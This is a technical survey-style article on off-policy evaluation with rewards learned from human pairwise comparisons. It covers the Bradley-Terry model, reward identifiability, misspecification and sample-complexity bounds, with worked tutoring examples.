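# Off-policy evaluation with rewards learned from human preferences: sample-complexity guarantees

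## Evaluating an untested policy from logged data and human comparisons

Off-policy evaluation uses only data collected under one decision-making rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which early choices affect later situations. In the standard version, the data include a numerical reward for every decision. In a newer version, people compare pairs of options, and an analyst infers a reward from their choices and uses it to estimate the untested rule's value.

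Even with recorded rewards, evaluating an untested policy is harder than ordinary testing in machine learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why by comparing it with classification. We can test a photograph classifier on labelled photographs held back from training, because the correct label stays the same whatever the classifier answers. But logged data only show what followed the decisions actually taken, and a new policy would often have decided differently.

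### States, actions and the value of a policy

The usual mathematical model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. At step $h$ the system is in some state $s$, and the decision-maker takes an action $a$, which yields a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current step, state and action (the Markov property). A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

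The policy value is the expected total reward when the policy governs the whole episode:

$$v^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r_1(s_1,a_1)+r_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

It lies between 0 and $H$. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ onwards if the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then follows $\pi$. It equals the immediate reward plus the expected Q-value at the next step, so anyone who knew the rewards and transition probabilities could compute it backwards from the end of the episode.

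In a made-up tutoring program with two steps, a pupil is either stuck or fluent, and the program offers either a hint or an exercise at each step. The reward is 0.6 for giving a stuck pupil a hint, 0.2 for giving a stuck pupil an exercise, and 0.9 for giving a fluent pupil an exercise. A stuck pupil becomes fluent with probability 0.5 after a hint and 0.2 after an exercise. For a pupil who starts out stuck, the policy "hint when stuck, exercise when fluent" has a value of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.35. This is also the Q-value of opening with a hint. Opening with an exercise and then following the policy has a Q-value of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.86.

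The analyst has to estimate all of these numbers. The policy being evaluated is called the target policy, and the one that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, perhaps an older version of the tutor that mostly set exercises.

### Two datasets and a two-stage estimate

The main theoretical treatment of the problem without recorded rewards is by Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume two separate datasets for every step of the episode:

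- The transition data are $K$ triples of state, action and next state, which the behaviour policy generated. They contain no rewards.
- The comparison data are $K_{HF}$ pairs of options, each with a record of which one a person preferred. An option here is a state together with an action, and the two options in a pair may involve different states.

Li and colleagues allow the comparison pairs to come from any fixed source, not just the behaviour policy. The source could be a pretrained model or an algorithm that explores without rewards. The target policy may therefore visit situations that are rare in the transitions, in the comparisons or in both.

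To get from choices to rewards, the analyst needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two options have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\Pr(\text{first option preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring the first option equal its reward minus the second option's reward. If the rewards are equal, each option is chosen half the time. In the tutoring example, a teacher comparing a hint with an exercise for a stuck pupil would pick the hint about 60% of the time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, and even then the better option is chosen only 73% of the time. Any single choice is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on having many of them.

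Li and colleagues use a closely related formula. In their model, a human chooses among the two options and a third, fixed option with reward zero, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The third option sets the absolute level of the rewards, which pairwise choices alone cannot determine.

The analyst first fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the observed choices most probable. The analyst then attaches the fitted rewards to the logged transitions and estimates the target policy's Q-function by fitted Q-evaluation, a series of regressions that works backwards from the last step. Averaging the first-step Q-values over the starting states and the target policy's actions gives the estimated policy value.

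Errors in the fitted reward carry over into the value estimate in proportion to how often the target policy encounters them. Suppose the fitted reward for giving a stuck pupil a hint is 0.7 instead of 0.6. The target policy gives such hints 1.5 times per episode on average, so the estimated value rises by 0.15, from 1.35 to 1.50. An equally large error in the reward for giving stuck pupils exercises would not affect the estimate, because the target policy never does this. If the reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the value shifts by at most $H\varepsilon$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for processes without a fixed end. However, comparison data can usually guarantee only a small average error over the kinds of options that people compared, not a small error everywhere.

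### Where the problem arises

Training a policy can itself require off-policy evaluation. In actor-critic methods, which are common in robotics, the critic estimates the value of the current policy, and the actor uses that estimate to improve the policy. The critic typically works with data from earlier versions of the policy, so its task is off-policy evaluation. When the reward comes from human preferences, the critic must evaluate the policy using human comparisons. Li and colleagues stress that the policy being evaluated during training may be arbitrary and far from optimal, so a theory that covers only good policies would not be enough.

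In medicine and education, another reason to evaluate a policy from logged data is that trying it on people is risky. Jiang and Xie point out that patients and students are part of the environment in these fields, and that accurate simulators of human biology or psychology are hard to build. *HOPE* (2023), a study of sepsis treatment and an intelligent tutoring system, warns that using a treatment policy whose value has been overestimated could increase deaths. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* concerns a policy for treating low blood pressure during surgery. The researchers had no simulated environment to test it in, so they reweighted the rewards in physicians' past records to reflect the new policy's choices. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* reports that a learned dosing policy looked better than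 clinicians' behaviour in retrospective data, but that the result still needs prospective validation.

Human feedback is harder to obtain than the rewards reweighted in the surgical study. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) observe that this feedback is sparse and may depend on several underlying factors at once. They found that existing evaluation methods estimated it poorly when applied directly. Like the comparison-based procedure, their method first reconstructs a reward for each step.

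Language models are the best-known use of human comparisons and a simple case of reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods treat prompts as independent, which makes $H = 1$ and the problem a contextual bandit. In their running example, taken from a public dataset of human feedback, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. The person preferred the answer Cyril Ramaphosa, which came with a reminder to check recent sources, to the answer Jacob Zuma. With a single step there are no later states to predict, so the Q-function is just the reward, and the policy value is the average reward of the model's responses over the distribution of prompts. Most of the difficulty then comes from learning the reward and from the difference between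 the responses people compared and those the target policy would give.

### What a sample-complexity guarantee states

Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. The simplest example is an average. If $n$ independent observations lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their average is within

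$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 observations are enough. Halving the error takes four times as many.

Guarantees in reinforcement learning have the same form, with extra factors that can matter far more than the desired accuracy. Jiang and Xie work through one for importance sampling, a method that weights each recorded episode by how much likelier its actions were under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. If the ratio is at most $C$ at each step, the required number of episodes is of order

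$$\frac{C^H V^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible total reward and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Suppose the behaviour policy flips a coin between two actions for 20 steps and the target policy always takes the same one. Then $C = 2$, and the factor $C^H$ exceeds a million. A result that treated the horizon as a constant would hide it. Methods that estimate a Q-function can avoid this exponential growth, but they need assumptions about the functions they fit, and those assumptions are as much a part of the guarantee as the formula.

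Many theorems leave out constant factors, so they give the rate at which the error falls but not a usable number of samples. Halving the error takes four times the data if it falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and sixteen times if it falls as $n^{-1/4}$. Some bounds hold with high probability, while others, including the one by Li and colleagues, limit the average error over possible datasets. An average error of $b$ still allows occasional large errors, but the error can exceed $10b$ in at most one dataset in ten.

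All the formulas so far are upper bounds. Each one limits the error of a particular method on every problem that meets the assumptions, though a better method or a sharper proof could improve it. A lower bound applies to all methods, including ones not yet invented. It shows that with fewer than a certain number of samples, every method fails on at least one problem in the class. The data requirement is settled only when the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants and logarithmic factors.

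Proofs of lower bounds often use two problems that produce nearly the same data but have different answers. Chen and colleagues use a process that gives a reward of 1 per step until it leaves its starting state, and 0 after that. A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 7.5 if the chance of staying is 96.3%, and about 8.2 if it is 97.6%. Observing 33 transitions from the starting state is not enough to tell the two cases apart reliably. Any method has at least a 10% chance of missing the true value by over 0.3 in at least one of them.

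### Evaluating one policy and searching for the best

Evaluation means estimating the value of a target policy fixed in advance, while policy learning means finding a policy whose value is close to the highest achievable. The two tasks use similar data and algorithms, but a guarantee for one is not a guarantee for the other.

A two-option example from Chen and colleagues shows that data can be sufficient to evaluate one option accurately but not to choose the better option reliably. Option 1 has a mean reward of 1 and option 2 a mean reward of 0, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain $N-1$ observations of option 1 and one of option 2. As $N$ grows, the error in evaluating option 1 shrinks towards zero, but choosing the option with the higher average remains unreliable because it favours whichever estimate happens to be too high. The average for option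 1 falls below its true mean of 1 half the time, and the single observation of option 2 is above 1 at least 15% of the time, so the wrong option is chosen with probability at least 0.075 however large $N$ becomes.

The usual fix is to subtract a penalty from each average, larger for options with fewer observations, and to choose the option with the highest penalised score. This works well for choosing an option, but the penalised score underestimates the option's value by design. A theorem about the quality of the chosen option therefore does not guarantee that its score is an accurate estimate of its value.

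One way to cover both tasks is to evaluate every candidate policy accurately at once. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy with the highest estimate is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this costs when states and actions are finite in number and the data include rewards. Let $d_m$ be the smallest nonzero probability with which the behaviour policy reaches any state and action at a given step, and $S$ the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes that suffice are:

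| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Evaluate one fixed policy | $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best | $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Evaluate every deterministic policy at once | $H^3S/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |

Yin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the search, so the extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable. Evaluation and learning also differ when a simulator can supply transitions on request. Chen and colleagues show that evaluation then needs a number of samples proportional to the number of states, whereas learning needs a number proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, because the search has to try actions that a fixed policy would never take.

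Li and colleagues prove an upper bound for evaluating one fixed target policy. They describe it as the first provable guarantee for off-policy evaluation from human preferences; the earlier theory of logged preference data that they review was about policy learning. The restriction to a fixed policy matters for actor-critic training, their leading application. If the actor has used the same records to arrive at the current policy, that policy depends on chance features of the data, and a bound for a policy fixed in advance does not directly cover it.

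## What human comparisons reveal about a policy's value

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. If teachers pick the hint over the exercise 60% of the time, rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 fit their choices, but so do 0.9 and 0.5, or 100.6 and 100.2. Even with unlimited comparison data, an analyst could not tell whether the same constant had been added to every reward.

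### The missing zero

With a fixed horizon, the missing constant doesn't change the differences between policies' values. If the analyst's rewards are too high by $c_h$ at step $h$, every policy's value is too high by $c_1 + \dots + c_H$, because every policy passes through each step exactly once. In the tutoring example, adding 0.3 to every reward raises the value of "hint when stuck, exercise when fluent" from 1.35 to 1.95 and the value of always setting exercises from 0.54 to 1.14, so the gap stays at 0.81. The analyst can therefore estimate how much better the target policy is than the behaviour policy, but not either policy's actual value.

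Even this depends on comparisons that link different states. In language-model data, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The analyst can then add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any choice probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For single responses, these constants don't change the differences in value between policies, since every policy faces the same prompts. In longer episodes they can, because policies lead to different states. Suppose teachers compared options only for pupils in the same state. Rewards lowered by 0.5 for all fluent pupils would fit the teachers' choices equally well, but would shrink the gap between the two tutoring policies from 0.81 to 0.66, since giving hints makes more pupils fluent. Comparisons between different states, as in the setup of Li and colleagues, remove this problem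 if they connect all the states at each step, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

### Episodes of different lengths

If policies can end an episode early, adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse their ranking. Suppose policy A earns 1 in a single step and stops, while policy B earns 0.2 in each of three steps. A's value is 1 and B's is 0.6. Adding 0.5 per step raises A's value to 1.5 and B's to 2.1, so B now ranks higher, even though the probability of every choice between single steps is unchanged.

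In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy under it is to never reach the goal. In their experiments, the standard method performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they corrected for this shift in reward. They suggest this is partly why researchers often make all episodes the same length.

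Padding short episodes with idle steps solves the problem only if the idle steps receive the same constant as the other steps. A then gets 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 and B gets 2.1, so the gap is 0.4 again. If an analyst instead sets the reward for idling to zero without any comparisons between idling and the other options, the problem remains.

### A third option worth nothing

Li and colleagues settle the constant by assumption, through the zero-reward option that raters may also choose. It is one fixed state and action at each step, and the choice probabilities are

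$$\Pr(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{1+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{fixed option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

The log of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the hint and the fixed option is $r_1$, the hint's reward, rather than a difference between two rewards. With rewards of 0.6 for the hint, 0.2 for the exercise and 0 for the fixed option, teachers would choose the hint 45% of the time, the exercise 30% and the fixed option 25%, and log(0.45/0.25) is about 0.6.

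Li and colleagues liken the fixed option to a rater making an error, and to the zero-utility option in economic models of choice. The first comparison seems strained to the extent that a rater who errs normally votes for the worse option, and nothing in the record marks the vote as an error. An analyst could check whether the assumption is realistic by counting how often raters pick the fixed option. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, they should pick it in 16% to 33% of comparisons. If they almost never did, the model would be wrong.

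The economic version is closer to something people can do, which is to reject both options. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on choices that include rejection, so a response's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. They note that a public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for "neither response is valid", but its creators used the label only to discard comparisons. However, rejection doesn't set the same zero for every prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one. In a longer episode, this variation would bring back the problem of state-specific constants.

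Another way to set the zero point for reward is to compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty one, which earns nothing by definition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if the size of the choice noise is known, unlimited comparisons among stretches of any length, including empty ones, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. It is unclear how a teacher would interpret the question of whether a hint is better than no lesson step at all.

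### Rewards in units of choice noise

None of these zeros fixes the scale. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with an extra noise parameter $T$:

$$\Pr(\text{first option preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)/T}}.$$

Doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every reward difference. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it reduces how often raters make the right choice from 90% to 75%. The standard fit sets $T = 1$, so it learns $r/T$. With raters at $T = 2$, the value of the better tutoring policy would be estimated as 0.675 instead of 1.35, even with unlimited data and a zero-reward option. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming $T = 1$, which in effect defines one unit of reward as the difference that people detect 73% of the time.

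For many purposes, the scale of the reward doesn't matter, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies learning the best language-model policy within a fixed distance of a reference model, which requires knowing the reward only up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt. But the scale can matter for evaluation. Someone deciding whether the tutor's benefits justify its cost needs to know how large the benefits are, and when someone compares values learned from two groups of raters, the difference may only reflect which group was more careful.

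The noise may also differ between options. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response its own average reward and standard deviation, and show that multiplying all of these by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. They resolve this by asking whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its average reward and standard deviation must both be 1. Existing preference datasets often lack these threshold labels, so they produced them with other reward models and language-model judges.

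Raters' errors can help an analyst, because their frequency can indicate how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to yield a win or a loss worth −10. Raters who see the outcomes and never err prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the gamble has a value of +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so these preferences don't show whether it is better than the safe action. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would occasionally choose the safe result over the win, about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Those rates would distinguish the cases in principle, but such errors are so rare that they would hardly do so in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring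 the sizes of rewards from error rates relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

### Win rate instead of reward

The win rate does not depend on the reward's zero point or scale. It is the probability that a rater prefers the target policy's response to a specified opponent's, averaged over prompts and responses. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures of a policy depend only on preference data. They require a measure to rise with the probability of being preferred and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Only the win rate meets both requirements, possibly after an increasing transformation of each preference probability. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, average reward is one of these transformed win rates, because it equals the average log-odds of winning plus a constant.

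Even under the Bradley–Terry model, average reward and win rate can rank a pair of policies differently. Suppose the opponent's responses always have a reward of 0. A policy whose responses always have a reward of 0.5 wins 62% of the time. A policy whose responses have a reward of 4 half the time and −2 the other half has a higher average reward, 1, but wins only 55% of the time, because a response that is far better than the opponent's still counts as only one win. The effect is small when rewards are between 0 and 1. Zhang and Ranganath also show that, when the model holds, the same policy maximises every version of the win rate against every opponent. The choice of measure can therefore matter when evaluating a given policy even if it makes no difference when searching for the best one.

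A win rate also depends on the opponent, and win rates for single steps don't add up to a win rate for an episode. In the multi-step problem that Li and colleagues study, an analyst who has only step-by-step comparisons therefore needs to infer rewards, which requires a model of how people choose.

### When the choice model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions can be wrong. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 78% of the time. If the true figure is 65%, no reward function can reproduce all three percentages under the model.

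Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit converges to in such cases. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer the first option in a pair. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the reward function that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \sigma(r_1-r_2)\big)\right],$$

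where $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ is the model's predicted probability and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The average runs over the pairs in the comparison data, so pairs that people compared more often count for more.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no reward function fitted them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting function the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. The learned rewards approached the best-fitting function about equally well in both cases, so an analyst could not tell from their convergence alone that the model was wrong.

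The best-fitting reward can rank responses wrongly even when most raters prefer the better response in each pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers three responses, with A truly better than B and B better than C. Raters easily notice what separates B from C but mostly overlook what makes A better. Suppose they prefer A to B and A to C 52.5% of the time each, and B to C 62% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so a policy that always gives response B appears more valuable than one that always gives A. If nobody had compared B with C, the fitted rewards would have been 0.1 for A and 0 for both B and C, which ranks A first. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs raters compared. Had raters been equally inattentive to every difference, the rewards would only have shrunk, as they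 do with noisier raters.

This problem may also arise in practice. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two models, and found cyclic patterns too large to be sampling noise. No single reward function can represent these cycles.

Disagreement between raters causes a similar problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry fit orders options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of the vote against each alternative. The exact result assumes infinite comparisons and a fully expressive class of reward functions, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. Suppose 60% of raters rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. But B averages 70%, with 40% against A and 100% against C, so the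 fit puts B first, with rewards of about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C.

The fit also doesn't recover the average of the raters' own rewards. Take three raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model. For one of them, option A is better than option B by 6, and for the other two it is worse by 1.5. On average, A is better by 1. But the first rater's strong preference can raise their probability of choosing A only to about 100%, so A gets 45% of the votes overall, and the fitted reward puts it 0.18 below B. With many comparisons from each rater, labelled by rater, the analyst could fit the three separately and average the results, given a shared scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that real datasets may contain as little as one comparison per person, with no rater label, which makes separate fits impossible.

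## Learning the reward from comparisons, and how fast its error shrinks

When people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, more comparisons bring the fitted reward closer to the true one. How fast the error shrinks depends partly on the size of the reward differences, because a nearly certain choice shows which option is better but gives little information about how much better.

### The loss and its curvature

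Let $u_i$ be the first option's reward minus the second's in comparison $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the first option with probability $\sigma(u_i) = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, so maximum likelihood amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(u_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(u_i)\big)\Big].$$

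For a single comparison, the derivative of this loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-y$, the predicted probability minus the outcome. At the true reward it averages to zero, so only chance moves the minimum away from the truth. How far chance moves it depends on the second derivative, or curvature:

$$\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) = \frac{1}{2+e^{u}+e^{-u}}.$$

This is also the slope $s$ of the logistic curve, the change in choice probability per unit of reward. Where the slope is small, very different rewards predict almost the same choices, so the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If people compare one pair $n$ times, the standard error of the fitted reward difference is roughly $1/\sqrt{ns}$.

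| True difference | Better option chosen | Slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

When the rewards of two options differ by 10, people pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a thousand comparisons, they would probably pick the better option every time, and the loss would then keep falling as the fitted difference grew, without ever reaching a minimum. Capping the rewards prevents this, but the cap, rather than the data, then determines the estimate.

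Theorems about reward learning therefore assume bounded rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope never falls below 0.197, which avoids the problem. But this assumption is a real restriction, because the noise in people's choices sets the unit of reward. If raters agree 95% of the time about a pair, its reward difference is 2.9 and the slope is only 0.048.

### Rewards that are linear in known features

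The simplest guarantee covers rewards of the form $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known list of $m$ features and the analyst has to learn only the weights $\theta$. In a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the two options' features in comparison $i$. If the comparisons vary in every direction of feature space, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

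$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side, a norm weighted by $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, equals the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences over the pairs that people compared. On the right, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible reward differences.

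The proof bounds the distance between the true weights and the weights that minimize the loss. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is nonzero only because of sampling noise, and its size is about $\sqrt{m/n}$ because the noise can point in $m$ directions. The loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, so its minimizer is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}/\gamma$ from the true weights.

The published lemma mistakenly takes $\gamma$ to be the slope at the largest absolute reward. The proof correctly uses the slope at twice that value, since two rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10. In that example, the correction makes the bound 146 times larger. The bound is pessimistic about large differences. For a single pair, the true standard error grows as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 12 at a difference of 5, whereas the bound grows as $1/\gamma$, which is 150. Zhu and colleagues' proof treats the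 noise in each choice as always large, although near-certain choices have little noise.

The data-weighted error can be small even when the error is large on pairs that people rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options whose rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare options 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and options 2 and 3 in the last. With probability 27%, the last comparison favors option 2, even though it is worse than option 3. The fitted reward then usually ranks option 1 or 2 highest, however large $n$ is, and a policy that picks the top-ranked option earns at least 1 unit less reward than the best option would. The data-weighted error stays small because the misjudged pair makes up only $1/n$ of the data.

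Yet the same fit accurately evaluates the best option, option 4, at least relative to option 3. No comparison included option 4, but the features imply that its lead over option 3 equals option 1's lead over option 2, and $n-1$ comparisons determine that lead.

### The smallest error any method can guarantee

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the rate $\sqrt{m/n}$ cannot be improved in general. They study $m$ items, each with its own reward, which is the linear model with one feature per item. For any estimator, there is a set of true rewards for which the expected squared error, in the data-weighted norm, is at least of order $m/n$. The error of maximum likelihood, measured the same way, is at most of the same order.

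The proof of the lower bound uses a list of candidate reward vectors that are about $\sqrt{m/n}$ apart. The length of the list grows exponentially with $m$, so picking out one candidate takes information proportional to $m$. The information that $n$ comparisons provide for telling two candidates apart is at most proportional to $n$ times the squared distance between them, which is also proportional to $m$. If the candidates are slightly closer together, the comparisons no longer provide enough information to pick one out.

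The two bounds match only if the largest possible reward difference stays fixed. For Bradley–Terry choices, this difference contributes a factor of about 8 to the gap when it is 1 and over 200,000 when it is 5. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error is infinite if the rewards are unbounded.

The unweighted error also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose there are 20 options with nearly equal rewards and a budget of 1,900 comparisons. If people compare each option only with the next one in a chain, each of the 19 links gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated reward difference across each link has a standard error of 0.2. The errors add up along the chain, so the estimated difference between the first and last options has a standard error of 0.87. If people instead compare one central option with each of the other 19, any two options are at most two links apart, and the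 standard error is at most 0.28.

More generally, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error is of order $m^2/n$ for the central design and for comparing all pairs equally often, but at least of order $m^3/n$ for a chain. They tested five designs with online workers who judged areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. The results broadly followed the theory, with all-pairs comparison doing best and the chain worst. Pukdee and colleagues also find that the connectivity of the comparisons is one of the main influences on how much data preference learning needs. In Li and colleagues' setup, the zero-reward option appears in every choice, so it serves as the central option.

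Asking people for comparisons need not require much more data than asking for numerical scores. Shah and colleagues show that, under comparable noise models, the error falls at the same rate for both, and only the constant factors differ. Those factors may favour comparisons, since in six of seven tasks, workers who compared items directly ordered them more reliably than workers who gave numbers. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 17% with numbers and 6% with comparisons.

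### From linear rewards to neural networks

If the true reward is not linear in the chosen features, more data will not remove the misfit. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* derives bounds for policies learned in this case, and they contain a constant term that does not shrink with the number of comparisons. An analyst can avoid such a term by using a neural network and enlarging it as the data grow. But the network's weights have no unique true values, so bounding their error is less useful. When Zhu and colleagues extended their own bound to nonlinear rewards, the new bound included a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

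Li and colleagues bound the error in the reward function itself. They assume that each option, recorded as a long list of numbers, lies on a smooth curved surface (a manifold) with a much smaller intrinsic dimension $d$. They also assume that the reward has two layers:

$$r_h(s,a) = f_h\big(\psi_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $\psi_h$ turns an option into $m$ features and $f_h$ turns the features into a reward. Both have smoothness $\alpha_r$, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. In the tutoring program, thousands of recorded numbers about a pupil might reflect 20 underlying quantities, and the reward might depend on only two features of these, such as confusion and fatigue. Unlike in the linear case, the analyst does not know the feature map $\psi_h$, so the network has to learn it.

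Their theorem on reward learning (Theorem 4.4) has a free parameter $\varepsilon_0$ between 0 and 1, which sets the size of the network. If $\eta_h$ is the distribution of the options that people compared, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int(\hat r_h-r_h)^2\,d\eta_h\right] \le O\left(\varepsilon_0^2 + \varepsilon_0^{-2m/\alpha_r}\,\frac{\log K_{HF}}{K_{HF}}\,\log^3\frac{2}{\varepsilon_0}\right).$$

The first term is the error from the network's limited ability to represent the reward. The second is the error from random noise in the data, and it grows with the network's size because a larger network can fit more of that noise.

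### From likelihoods to rewards

To see where the theorem comes from, let $e$ be the largest gap between the true reward and the closest function the network can represent. By definition, the fitted function's likelihood is at least as high as that of this closest function. Changing every reward by at most $e$ changes the logarithm of any choice probability by at most $2e$. The fitted function's average log-likelihood is therefore at most $2e$ below that of the true reward. (Li and colleagues use $4e$, which doesn't affect the rate.)

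A function far from the truth would rarely do so well. Suppose that for some comparison the true choice probabilities are $p$ and a candidate function's are $q$. The square root of the likelihood ratio $q/p$ then has the expected value

$$\sum\sqrt{pq} = 1-\tfrac12 H^2, \qquad H^2 = \sum\big(\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big)^2,$$

where the sums run over the three options and $H$ is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities. Over $K_{HF}$ independent comparisons, the expected value shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-K_{HF}\bar H^2/2)$, where $\bar H^2$ is the average of $H^2$ over the pairs people compare. A distant candidate will almost never match the true reward's likelihood. The network can represent infinitely many candidates, but a finite list of $N$ functions approximates them all closely enough. Ruling out bad luck for the whole list adds a term proportional to $\log N$, so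 up to constants

$$\bar H^2 \le e + \frac{\log N}{K_{HF}}.$$

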